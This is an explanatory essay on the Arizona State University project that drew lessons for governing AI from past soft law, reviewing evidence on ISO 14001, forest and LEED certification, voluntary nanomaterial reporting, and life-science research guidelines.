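# Lessons for AI from Past Uses of Soft Law: The Arizona State University Project

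## What soft law is and what the Arizona State project studied

Soft law means rules that set expectations for people and organisations but that government does not directly enforce. One example is the age rating on a video game. In the United States, these ratings come from the Entertainment Software Rating Board. The games industry created the board to keep Congress from mandating labels, as the policy researcher Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez explained in a podcast from the Carnegie Council (2021), an ethics institute in New York. Hard law is law that the state can enforce. If a driver breaks a speed limit, for example, a police officer can stop them and a court can fine them. From 2019, Gutierrez and others at Arizona State University studied how soft law had fared in four older fields of technology, to judge how far it could govern artificial intelligence (AI).

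The group took its definition from its leader, the law professor Gary Marchant. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) defined soft law as instruments that "set forth substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government." Such instruments can sometimes be enforced indirectly. If a company publicly commits to a code of conduct and then ignores it, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could pursue the broken promise as a deceptive business practice, even though the code itself is not legally binding. In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (ICT stands for information and communication technologies), Thierer (2020) classed a measure as hard law if an authority formally issues it, follows accepted procedures, and makes it binding. A formal act of deregulation is therefore hard law too.

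The main forms of soft law are:

- Private standards, which are written specifications from non-state bodies. By early 2019 the engineering society IEEE had approved work on fourteen standards for the ethics and governance of AI.
- Certification programs, in which a certifying body confirms that a company, product or building meets a standard.
- Codes of conduct, professional guidelines and best practices, such as the voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering research that a conference at Asilomar, California, produced in 1975.
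- Statements of principle, which can come from a single company. Google published seven for its AI work in 2018.
- Voluntary programs and public-private partnerships, in which firms take on commitments that no statute demands of them.
- Government guidance that tells firms what an authority expects without binding them. More than a dozen governments had issued guidelines of this sort for self-driving vehicles by 2021, as Marchant wrote in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021).

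Marchant also includes what he and the ethicist Wendell Wallach call "process soft law", such as an oversight system within a company's board of directors.

### The pacing problem

One of the reasons scholars most often give for turning to soft law is the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than legislation and regulation can. According to Gutierrez, this gap arises because a new technology needs money and ideas, whereas a statute needs legislators to agree, an executive to sign and the affected interests to go along. Agencies also face delays because, as Thierer notes, US rulemaking typically requires hearings, a round of public comment and a cost-benefit analysis. Courts are no quicker. When a federal appeals court decided the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, it was ruling on conduct about six years old, and the industry had since moved on to other products.

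Thierer adds that once people have a technology, they expect more of it, and soon, so regulators who act late have to contend with settled habits as well as new products.

Marchant traces his interest in soft law to an off-the-record meeting in the mid-2000s, where US federal agencies discussed nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In the Carnegie Council podcast, he recalled that every agency there expected to rely mainly on soft law, alongside existing regulation, for about the next ten years. This is one participant's memory of a private meeting some fifteen years earlier, so it deserves only modest weight. By his account, the agencies said they could not write regulations until they had definitions and methods of measurement. If so, part of the delay came from missing knowledge, which faster procedures would not have supplied.

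### Marchant's case for soft law in AI

In 2017, Elon Musk called for governments to regulate AI as they regulate food, drugs, aircraft and cars. Marchant replied in January 2019 that AI was a poor fit for that model. Its applications cut across many industries and agency jurisdictions, which made a coordinated response difficult. Agencies traditionally deal with health, safety and environmental risks, but several worries about AI, including lost jobs, biased algorithms and the dangers of a future superintelligence, lay outside any existing agency's jurisdiction. No regulatory system was keeping pace with AI's development. The technology's risks, benefits and direction were all highly uncertain, so a regulator who acted early would have to guess. Competing governments were also reluctant to slow their own industries. Marchant concluded that, short of a disaster, comprehensive regulation would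 not arrive for some time, and that soft law would fill most of the gap "at least in the short term".

This was a forecast about what was feasible, and Marchant acknowledged that soft law was a second-best solution. Only the "good guys" comply. Firms can use a code to appear to be dealing with a problem when they are not. The language is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and soft law reassures the public less than a regulator would. He also saw several advantages. Organisations can adopt and revise soft law quickly, try several versions at once, address concerns that no agency has the authority to address, and apply the same text across national borders.

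Soft law lacks direct enforcement, so Marchant proposed recruiting other parties to enforce it. Insurers could make sound risk management a condition of liability coverage, as some had done for nanotechnology. Funders could attach conditions to grants, journals to publication, and business partners to contracts. In an injury lawsuit, a court could treat a firm's departure from a well-known standard as evidence that it had failed to take reasonable care. With Wallach, he also proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee to track the many overlapping AI programs and point out gaps and contradictions, though he left open who would fund or staff it. For AI, nearly all of these measures were still only possibilities. The Arizona State project examined whether such pressures had worked for earlier technologies.

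The forecast has fared differently in the European Union and the United States. The EU adopted a comprehensive AI Act in 2024, although BIICL's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces several of its requirements to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. The United States has no equivalent federal statute, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that states such as Colorado and California have been passing their own laws in its absence.

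Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the absence of a technology-specific statute does not necessarily leave a gap, because the general law of injury, contract, property and crime already covers most of what new technologies do. Fraud law, for example, still applies when the fraudster uses a chatbot. He therefore thinks rapid change rarely calls for new law, and that rules written in haste tend to protect the largest firms. He also criticizes government soft law. When formal rulemaking becomes too burdensome, agencies turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which he considers less transparent and less accountable to voters.

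Marchant and Dickinson disagree less than it first appears, because Marchant's indirect enforcement relies partly on the same general law. The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices and the courts' standard of reasonable care both predate AI. The disagreement matters most for harms that general law handles badly. An injured person can sue the firm responsible, but a lawsuit works poorly against mass unemployment or a catastrophe that leaves no one able to collect damages. For such harms, Dickinson's argument is a weaker answer to Marchant's concern about a gap.

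Others have since argued for soft law on partly different grounds. Pearl, in the *Dickinson Law Review*, lists six barriers to US regulation of AI, including speed, political gridlock, policymakers' limited expertise and industry capture of regulators. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, bases much of its case on recent Supreme Court decisions that make agency rules easier to challenge. If it is right, reliance on soft law could continue beyond the technology's early, uncertain years, because agencies would still be in a weak legal position.

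### Whose rules count

Scholars, including the project's own contributors, differ on what counts as soft law. Marchant includes government-run programs. Thierer also includes agency workshops, informal consultations and "sandboxes", which are trial runs under alternative regulatory arrangements. He concedes that the term has no settled technical meaning and prefers to speak of a continuum. Coglianese, in *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, acknowledges that agencies issue non-binding guidance and sponsor voluntary programs, but his case studies cover only standards and certification programs from non-governmental bodies.

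The choice of definition affects what each study can show. Disappointing results from a private forestry certificate reveal little about a voluntary program run by a regulator, because the regulator can hint at binding rules if firms stay away. The broad definition, in turn, makes it hard to tell how much of any success is due to soft law, because many of the instruments on Thierer's list operate together with hard law or borrow their authority from government.

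### The project and its funding

The Center for Law, Science and Innovation at Arizona State's law school ran the project, with Marchant as its faculty director. Thirty people from universities, companies and non-profits met in Washington in January 2020 to examine how soft law had worked in the four earlier fields. ASU Law's *Workshop on the Governance of AI through Soft Law* (2020) dates the meeting to 10 January, while Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), in their introduction to a later collection of the project's papers, give 9 January.

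The research had three phases. In the first, scholars looked at past uses of soft law and published their results in a fall 2020 special issue of *Jurimetrics*, an American Bar Association journal on law and technology. In the second, the team compiled a database of existing soft law programs for AI. The third phase focused on strategies for making such programs more effective and credible, and led to a collection of articles published with the IEEE in December 2021.

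Four invited scholars wrote the historical case studies:

| Author | Affiliation at the time | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Cary Coglianese | University of Pennsylvania | Environmental technologies |
| Diana Bowman | Arizona State University | Nanotechnology |
| Adam Thierer | Mercatus Center, George Mason University | Information and communication technologies |
| Yvonne Stevens | Arizona State University | Life sciences |

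The Charles Koch Foundation, a philanthropy of the American industrialist Charles Koch known for supporting free-market scholarship, funded the project. Arizona State University's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence* lists a grant of $460,000 for September 2019 to June 2022, and the university's *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2* lists another $430,000 for January 2023 to August 2024. "Phase 2" appears to mean a second round of funding, since the team had reached the last of its three research phases under the first grant.

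An article from the third phase includes a declaration that the funder had no role in designing the study, collecting and analysing data, preparing the manuscript or deciding to publish. The declaration does not address how the question came to be framed, and the framing did favour soft law. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* describes soft law as an alternative to traditional frameworks "that can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated". Two employees of the Charles Koch Institute, a sister organisation of the foundation, also contributed a paper to the 2021 collection, which recommended hard law for government use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial use. Still, there is little sign that the funding bought favourable findings about past uses of soft law. Coglianese reported modest participation and small environmental effects, and Marchant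 described the historical case studies as showing "a really mixed record".

### What the comparison could establish

*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020), the concluding article of the special issue, aimed to draw the four fields together. It set out to compare the factors that led organisations to implement soft law and to identify the characteristics that distinguish soft law from hard law. Implementation is a limited measure, because a company can adopt a standard, pass every audit and pollute as much as before. Coglianese looked separately at how many firms had taken part and, where the evidence allowed, at what had happened to the environment.

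The method was a qualitative comparison of chosen cases. Coglianese writes that his three are "in no sense" a representative sample of environmental soft law; he picked them because they are among the best established and best studied. That is a sensible way to find evidence, but it misses programs that collapsed early and left little to study. If the choice biases his results, it probably does so in soft law's favour, which makes his sober conclusions harder to dismiss. Thierer (2021), in the blog post *New Jurimetrics Article*, mentions dozens of interviews and extensive historical research, and his article deals mainly with the United States. Interviews are good evidence of why people joined a program but weaker evidence of what would have happened without it.

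Comparing the fields is also difficult because forestry, nanotechnology and internet domain names differ in so many ways that a better result in one does not by itself show what caused it. The article compares all four fields with AI on the ground that each technology can significantly change society, which is a loose similarity. The environmental cases fit least well. Marchant's argument about AI depends heavily on how fast AI is developing, but Coglianese attributes the appeal of environmental soft law chiefly to political deadlock in Congress and weak public institutions in poorer countries, neither of which requires a fast-moving technology.

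## Private standards and certification in environmental protection

Coglianese studied four environmental programs: a standard for how firms should manage their effects on the environment, two rival forest labels, and a rating system for buildings. All four use certification by an outside auditor or reviewer. The programs date from the 1990s, so researchers have had time to compare members with non-members, which provides evidence on whether a voluntary standard changes what firms do.

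### How ISO 14001 certification works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations. In 1996 it adopted ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, which are the plans, procedures and records a firm uses to track its environmental effects. ISO cannot impose the standard. According to Coglianese, businesses were interested partly because they hoped that visibly managing their own affairs would reduce pressure for more regulation.

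A firm that adopts ISO 14001 follows a plan-do-check-act cycle. It identifies its environmental effects and sets objectives, carries out its plans, measures the results, corrects what went wrong, and starts again. A factory that uses a lot of water might aim to cut its use by 10%, write procedures for doing so, read the meters every month, and change the procedures if usage has not fallen enough.

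A firm can declare that it conforms to the standard, or it can pay an accredited auditor to certify that it does. The auditor reads the documents and interviews staff, from line workers to managers, to find out whether the system meets the standard and whether people follow it. If the auditor finds faults, the firm can correct them and still receive its certificate. The firm then undergoes an audit every year and a full reassessment every three years. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), put the initial cost of setting up a system and having it audited at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

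An accreditation body watches auditors at work and reassesses them every four years, and auditors may not do consulting work for a firm that is seeking certification. But the firm pays for the audit, the findings go to its top management, and nobody has to publish them, so neighbours, customers and investors learn only that a factory is certified. Coglianese thinks a firm is unlikely to lose its certificate.

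The larger weakness is that ISO 14001 certifies a process and requires no particular environmental result. The factory in the example would also have qualified if it had chosen to cut its water use by 1%. ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), the final draft of the newest edition, contains no specific performance criteria and states that two organisations doing similar work can have different performance goals and both conform. A firm must commit to obeying environmental law, but Potoski and Prakash point out that it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

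ISO published the new edition in April 2026. ISO wrote in its announcement that performance, rather than process, now "becomes the defining measure". This is hard to reconcile with the draft, which still lets firms choose their own goals. DNV, which certifies firms to the standard, reports that the revision aimed to clarify existing requirements and limit new ones.

### How many firms joined, and what changed

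In 2019 about 7,500 facilities in the United States, belonging to some 3,600 organisations, held ISO 14001 certificates. At least 370,000 American facilities affect the environment enough to need a permit under the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act. From these figures, Coglianese estimated that at most 2% of the facilities that could benefit had a certified system. An unknown number of other firms follow the standard without seeking a certificate.

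Participation has grown since then. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary of ISO's annual count, lists 676,232 certificates worldwide for 2024, up from 300,410 in 2023. The increase is largely due to missing Chinese data in 2023. Umweltbundesamt's *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025), a data series from Germany's environment agency, notes that China's accreditation body did not take part in that year's survey. From 2022, when Chinese data were included, to 2024, the number of certificates rose by about 28%. China now holds more than half of all certificates, and the United States holds 5,343, less than 1%. If each American certificate still covers about two facilities, as in 2019, about 11,000 American facilities are certified, or about 3% of those with permits.

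The effects of certification are hard to measure because firms choose whether to seek it. A firm whose managers already care about pollution is more likely to join and might have cut its pollution anyway, so crediting the program with those cuts introduces selection bias. Firms also choose their own goals. One may save water while another reduces hazardous waste, and no single measure covers both.

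In Coglianese's view, the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski have probably dealt with these problems best. They used two measures that apply to facilities whatever their goals, time spent out of compliance with environmental regulations and releases of toxic chemicals, and corrected statistically for selection. In their 2006 book *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they found that certified facilities spent on average one week less out of compliance than other facilities. Coglianese calculates from their results that certified facilities ranked at most about three percentiles better on toxic releases. He adds that even these differences could come from better paperwork, since facilities report their own releases and some regulations concern record-keeping.

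Potoski and Prakash's 2005 article is more favourable. They studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. They estimated that joining reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance with air pollution rules by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. The difference in the raw averages was much smaller, at about four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%.

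Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the correction for selection. Potoski and Prakash first modelled which facilities join, using traits such as size, emissions, past violations and the number of government inspections. They then estimated the effect of joining, allowing for many of the same traits and for unmeasured factors that might influence both joining and compliance. The correction increased the estimated effect, which implies that the facilities that joined would have had worse records than the others had they not joined. Selection can lead researchers to underrate a program as well as overrate it. But the 25-day estimate depends heavily on the model, and Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that they had no data on other voluntary programs that might account for some of the effect.

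Low participation makes the overall effect small on either estimate. Suppose 2% of facilities are certified, each of them spends one week less out of compliance, and the other 98% do not change. The average gain across all facilities is then 2% of 168 hours, or about 3.4 hours. If each certified facility gains 25 days instead of a week, the average is 12 hours.

Some recent research finds a stronger association. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) links wider adoption of ISO 14001 to lower energy intensity and greenhouse gas emissions. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), an article from Estonia's standards body, describes preliminary work by its Canadian counterpart that associated a 1% increase in certifications with a 0.14% reduction in emissions per unit of GDP. If certification caused that reduction, a country that doubled its certificates would cut its emissions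 intensity by about 9%. That effect seems too large for a standard whose certified facilities differ so little from others. Countries that gain certificates may also be tightening their environmental laws or moving away from heavy industry.

### Two labels for forests

Forest certification standards require a management system and also cover how people treat the forest and those who work in it. Governments failed to reach a binding agreement on forests at the 1992 environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. The World Wildlife Fund and other organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) the following year. The American timber and paper industry's trade association responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which began as a code of conduct for the association's members. An independent non-profit organisation has run the program since 2000.

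The FSC divides each of its ten principles into criteria and indicators that an auditor can check. Under the principle on community relations and workers' rights, for example, one American criterion is that managers should meet or exceed health and safety law, and one indicator is that contracts include safety requirements. SFI also divides its principles into indicators, but it generally gives forest managers more freedom. Both programs also certify the chain of custody, tracking wood from the forest to the finished product so that a label on a table refers to timber from a certified forest. The business seeking certification chooses and pays the auditor in both programs.

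| | Forest Stewardship Council | Sustainable Forestry Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1993, by the World Wildlife Fund and others | 1995, by the American Forest & Paper Association |
| Standard-setting | Economic, social and environmental members have equal voting weight | Outside experts review the standards, followed by public comment and workshops |
| Style | More prescriptive, with more requirements on the ground | More flexible |
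| Certified area, about 2019 | About 500 million acres in 82 countries | 364 million acres in the United States and Canada |
| Share of forest | Up to 5% worldwide | About 23% of the two countries' forests |

The political scientist Lars Gulbrandsen estimated that about 11% of the world's forests are certified under at least one scheme, after adjusting for forests that hold more than one certificate. The certified share of timber is higher because loggers do not harvest every forest. In 2017 the harvest from FSC forests equaled 23% of the world's industrial roundwood, which is logs used for lumber, paper and similar purposes.

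The evidence that certification protects forests is weak. Coglianese cites a 2018 study of Mexico by Allen Blackman and colleagues, who found no evidence that FSC certification reduced deforestation. In Sweden, Laura Villalobos, Jessica Coria and Anna Nordén (2018) concluded that certification had improved none of the environmental outcomes they examined. Managers of certified forests do report more careful management in surveys, but they are describing their own work. Studies of two countries cannot show whether certification works worldwide, and the legal scholar Errol Meidinger doubts that researchers will ever have scientifically persuasive evidence either way.

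Another reason to expect little effect on deforestation is that a certification label rewards people who sell wood, whereas in many parts of the world people clear forests to farm the land and gain nothing from certifying timber. Most FSC-certified land is in places with less pressure to clear forest, with 51% in Europe and 33% in North America. More than half of the world's countries have none.

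### Points for green buildings

Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED) is a rating system for buildings. The US Green Building Council, a non-profit organisation whose members include developers and city planners, launched it in 1998 with 19 pilot projects. A building earns points for features such as energy use, water efficiency, materials and location. The maximum is 100 points, plus 10 bonus points. A building needs 40 points for basic certification, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum. The project's manager submits documents online to a separate organisation, Green Building Certification Inc., and can revise and appeal almost without limit by paying further fees.

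LEED adds points from different features into one total, so a developer can pursue the easiest ones. Critics have also questioned why LEED certified a garage that added 1,700 parking spaces to the centre of Santa Monica, California.

LEED shows how a government can make a private standard binding on some builders. In 2003 the General Services Administration, which constructs and manages US federal buildings, began to require LEED certification for all new federal building projects, and by 2020 it required Gold certification. Contractors on these projects had to meet the standard, although the Green Building Council still wrote it.

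Coglianese understates LEED's reach in the United States, apparently because of an error in the units. He reports that 37,840 certified projects covered about 5.7 million square feet in 2020, only 0.006% of the country's 97 billion square feet of commercial space. The average project would then measure 150 square feet, about the size of a bedroom, so the total should almost certainly be 5.7 billion. That would make the average about 150,000 square feet, in line with the 190,000 implied by his worldwide totals. It would also raise LEED's share of commercial floor space to nearly 6%, which is still modest but about a thousand times the share he reports. The corrected share also fits another estimate he cites, by Jeroen van der Heijden, that LEED had covered 8.7% of new built space since 1993.

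Researchers disagree about whether LEED-certified buildings save energy. Ali Amiri and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of energy use in practice and found ten in which certified buildings were more efficient and eight that did not show this. In some cases the certified buildings did worse. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it is not strong evidence in LEED's favour.

Building age, as well as selection bias, can skew these comparisons. LEED buildings are newer than most others, and new buildings are likely to have better insulation and heating whether or not they are certified. The ratings have also been based on design documents, while energy use depends partly on how much the occupants use the heating and air conditioning. The Green Building Council has begun to include measured performance in its newer standards, but nearly all the buildings certified by 2020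 earned their ratings without it.

### Why firms join and what keeps them honest

Potoski and Prakash compare a voluntary program to a club. Members bear the cost of meeting its rules in return for a shared good reputation that outsiders cannot use. The managers they interviewed valued ISO 14001 for this reputation to different degrees. One flew an ISO 14001 flag over the plant, while another doubted that most consumers had heard of the standard. Business partners can provide a stronger incentive. Ford, for instance, required its suppliers to become certified, and Marchant later proposed this kind of contractual pressure for AI.

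A good reputation also attracts firms that want the benefit without the effort. Coglianese warns of greenwashing, in which a firm uses an environmental program to look cleaner than it is. ISO 14001 is open to this because it certifies procedures, and LEED because it has mostly certified designs. Stricter entry requirements would help, but Coglianese notes that when program designers offer larger rewards, they tend to add paperwork and audits to keep out undeserving firms, and participation can fall as a result.

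Competition between standards could worsen greenwashing if firms choose the easiest label, or it could push each program to become more credible. Gulbrandsen and Meidinger both argue that competition with the FSC led SFI to improve. That is encouraging, but a shopper who sees two forest labels may not know what either means.

Coglianese also lists the advantages of soft law. The three cases most clearly support feasibility, since the FSC was at work within about a year of governments' failure to agree at Rio. He suggests that soft law may be easier to adapt, but ISO, which reviews its standards every five years, issued new editions of ISO 14001 only in 2004, 2015 and 2026. Voluntary programs may cost businesses less, since a firm joins only if it expects to benefit, but firms that would find it expensive to clean up therefore stay out. Good practices may spread to firms that never join, in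 which case comparisons between members and non-members would miss part of the benefit, because both groups would have improved.

The last advantage Coglianese lists is that soft law can reinforce hard law, as with the federal requirement for LEED. Some soft law programs also depend on hard law, because they work only when firms face the threat of regulation or enforcement. He cites a study of the Clean Charles 2005 Initiative, a voluntary water pollution program that succeeded mainly because the authorities were threatening enforcement. In *Motivating without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash similarly conclude that the most effective voluntary environmental programs depend on regulatory threats and pressure from local communities, and that even then the measured effects are usually small.

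The data on ISO 14001 partly support this view. Potoski and Prakash found that facilities were more likely to join if they had received more government inspections or were in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants. The effect of inspections was modest. The probability of joining was 1.9% for facilities with few inspections and 2.6% for those with many. Past fines and enforcement actions made no clear difference. These results concern the decision to join, so they do not show whether certified firms would behave worse under weaker regulation. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work in that case.

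Soft law may also weaken the threat of regulation that it depends on. Firms adopted environmental management systems partly because they hoped to avoid new rules. If legislators accept a voluntary program as a substitute for regulation, firms lose one reason to take the program seriously. Coglianese says such programs could reduce support for stronger laws, but he does not show that this happened with management systems, forests or buildings.

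## Codes, voluntary reporting and research guidelines in three other fields

A company that seeks ISO 14001 certification must let an auditor inspect its factory, but most soft law programs for nanotechnology had no auditors. They relied on companies to voluntarily send information to a regulator or follow a set of principles. Bowman's article for the Arizona State project, *The Role of Soft Law in Governing Nanotechnologies*, covers this field, and Stevens's *Soft Law Governance* covers the life sciences.

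### Asking companies for data on nanomaterials

Nanomaterials can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. In the mid-2000s regulators knew little about which ones companies were making or whether they were toxic, and US chemicals law was of limited help to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the agency before it makes a chemical that is not on an official inventory. But a nanoscale version of a listed chemical needs no notice, because it has the same molecular identity and so counts as the same chemical.

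In January 2008 the EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, a voluntary reporting program with two parts and no penalty for companies that did not take part. The basic part asked companies that made, imported, processed or used nanomaterials to submit within six months what they already knew about each material's properties, hazards, uses and safe handling. The in-depth part asked them to sponsor new tests.

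Agency staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By the deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), the totals had risen to 29 participants and 123 materials by December 2008, and four companies had joined the in-depth part. Seven more participants had promised data, but the second year added little. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) gives a later count of 31 companies and 132 materials.

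To find out how much it was missing, the EPA compared these reports with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products advertised as containing them. It identified 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form, of which participants had reported 28. Coverage of individual materials was much lower because one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. The EPA estimated that companies had left about 90% of commercial nanomaterials unreported. That figure is rough because the catalogue did not separate research samples from commercial products, and some of the consumer goods, such as cosmetics, fell outside the Act. But even if half the materials were wrongly included, about 80% of the rest would still be unreported. The reports contained very few studies of toxicity or of what happens to the materials in the environment.

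The agency still judged the program a success at the halfway point, partly because it had learned how companies handled nanomaterials and how it might structure binding requirements. It also conceded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, treated the same results as a failure in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), its response to the interim report.

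Abbott and colleagues base their explanation of the low turnout mainly on what industry and government participants said at a 2011 conference. Companies saw few benefits in reporting and several risks, including attention from regulators, activists and the press. Some were unsure whether their products met the definition of nanotechnology, and others did not want them described that way. Companies had some reason to worry about regulators. EPA staff found 18 materials in the submissions that might count as new chemicals, and the program helped them identify several companies that needed to file legal notices.

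Britain's environment department had opened a similar scheme in September 2006. By its seventh quarterly update, the scheme had received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from academics. Australia issued a voluntary call for information on the types and volumes of nanomaterials in industrial use there during 2008. Neither government penalised companies that did not report. EPA officials concluded from other countries' experience that such programs needed confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. The American program had all three, so its poor results are hard to blame on those parts of its design.

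### Preparing for hard law or standing in for it

Whether the EPA program failed depends partly on its purpose. In *Soft Law and Nanotechnology*, Malloy distinguishes "precursive" soft law, which prepares for hard law, from soft law with other purposes. Some programs substitute for hard law by relying on social norms or offering a benefit, such as a certificate, that a firm loses if it breaks its commitments. Others supplement existing law, as when an agency publishes guidance on what a statute requires.

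Malloy was not surprised by the weak results of the American and British reporting schemes. Companies have strong reasons to keep safety information to themselves, or not to produce it at all, and many nanotechnology firms were start-ups with little expertise in health and safety. The schemes' precursive purpose further discouraged reporting, since a company that sent in data was helping a regulator write rules that might later bind it. But even a failed program can be useful if, as Malloy suggests, regulators may have to show that a voluntary approach has failed before they can justify a compulsory one.

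Binding rules did follow. By 2012 the EPA required manufacturers of carbon nanotubes (microscopic cylinders of carbon) to report new products and uses before marketing them, and it was developing wider reporting and testing rules. The European Union had adopted labelling, notification and safety requirements for nanomaterials in cosmetics, and Australia required notice of certain new industrial nanomaterials. In 2018 slides for ASU Law, Bowman called the EPA's voluntary program "underwhelming" and listed a reporting rule among the American measures then in place. Marchant therefore overstated the case in his 2021 article for Carnegie Council when he wrote that the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology, unless he meant a statute written for it.

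The voluntary stage was also slow. The EPA held its first public meeting on the idea in June 2005, launched the program two and a half years later, and closed it in December 2009. The agency spent more than four years on a program that most companies ignored, although Marchant claims speed as one of soft law's main advantages.

Some other attempts to gather data went better. Staff from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body with no regulatory power, visited workplaces and offered technical help. Malloy considers this fairly successful, though expensive and limited to a few firms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, pooled money and work from governments, industry and universities. According to Bowman's slides, its testing program produced more than 780 studies on 11 priority materials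 in seven years.

Hard law prompted another voluntary effort. After the EPA began to require a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product, 12 companies formed the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon in 2010 and proposed shared tests on a representative set of materials. They had a clear incentive to cooperate because a joint program would cost less than separate studies.

### Frameworks and codes of conduct

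In 2005 the chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund, then called Environmental Defense, began work on a procedure for managing the risks of nanomaterials, which they published in 2007 as the Nano Risk Framework. A company that follows it describes the material and its uses, profiles its life cycle, evaluates the risks and assesses ways to manage them. The company then decides what to do, records its reasons, and reviews the decision as new information arrives. If data are missing, it must say so and explain how it dealt with the gap.

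By March 2011, about 21,000 people had viewed the framework online and users had downloaded it about 10,000 times, according to a DuPont executive. Those numbers measure interest, and Abbott and colleagues found little public information about whether companies had applied the framework or what difference it made. In *Nanotechnology, Soft Law, Tort Liability and Insurance*, Marchant described companies' uptake of such programs as "quite limited". ISO did, however, base a 2011 standard on the framework. A procedure can also help regulators without becoming common practice because, as Malloy points out, an agency that wants to require a practice needs only enough firms using it to show that it is feasible and effective.

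The European Commission's code of conduct for nanotechnology research, adopted in February 2008, was much less specific. The Commission asked member governments to encourage research organisations to follow seven principles: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. The code itself set no penalty for laboratories that ignored them. The Commission had planned to revise the code every two years but had not done so by February 2012. It learned from consultations that few people knew about the code and that the principles were too general to apply easily. It responded with a project to promote the code and a self-assessment tool called the CodeMeter.

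Codes also need money and staff. The Royal Society and three partners launched the Responsible NanoCode in Britain in 2008. Firms were supposed to follow its principles or explain why they had not. Its organisers refused money from nanotechnology companies to avoid conflicts of interest, and the project slowed when public and charitable funding fell during the recession. The GoodNanoGuide, an online collection of safe working practices, accepted industry money, and its director acknowledged that this reduced its credibility with some groups.

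Another reason to expect little from codes that rely on social norms, according to Malloy, is that people can punish a breach only if they can see it, and companies make most decisions about nanomaterials in private. Norms also weaken in large, varied industries whose members seldom deal with one another. Suppose a code tells a company to protect its workers, and an environmental manager thinks this means delaying a new product. Because the principle is vague and colleagues want to launch on time, the manager may settle on a reading that allows the launch. A code can strengthen the manager's position by showing that respected outsiders agree, but colleagues can answer that it is not binding.

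Norms are easier to establish when following them requires little sacrifice. The Foresight Institute, a think tank, wrote guidelines to discourage the development of nanomachines that could copy themselves without human control. Abbott and colleagues credit the guidelines with helping to build a strong ethical consensus against such machines, and engineers who studied possible designs for NASA took care to follow the guidelines. But nobody could yet build the machines, so no company had to give up a product.

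### Journals and funders in the life sciences

Scientists have also written rules for themselves. After researchers learned in 1973 to combine DNA from different organisms, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium on the work, as The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* recounts. The Asilomar guidelines followed in February 1975 and set terms for continuing the research. The scientific community suspended some experiments and adopted containment measures for potentially dangerous material. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding as well as its colleagues' approval.

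Research on human embryonic stem cells followed a similar course, with journals enforcing the guidelines. These cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. *The Legal and Regulatory Context for Human Gene Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, classes the guidelines from the US National Academies and the International Society for Stem Cell Research as voluntary self-regulation. Marchant wrote in his article for Carnegie Council that researchers who want to publish in any top academic journal must show that they followed the agreed standards.

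If a laboratory makes an important discovery but cannot show that it met those standards, an editor can reject the paper without going to court or proving that anyone broke a law. The researchers may then lose credit for the discovery, which would have improved their chances of getting jobs and grants. Moving to a country with looser laws does not help if they still want to publish in the same journals. Checking also takes journals fairly little work, because authors supply the evidence. Marchant adds that soft law works better when people regard it as legitimate, and stem cell researchers had reason to accept standards that came from their own scientific bodies.

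The journals' requirement puts little pressure on those with no interest in publishing, who may include clinics that sell unproven treatments and companies that keep their results secret. Journals also act after the research is finished, so they can refuse to publish an unethical experiment but cannot stop it. Marchant calls the requirement "a powerful incentive" but gives no figures on how often researchers complied before and after journals adopted it.

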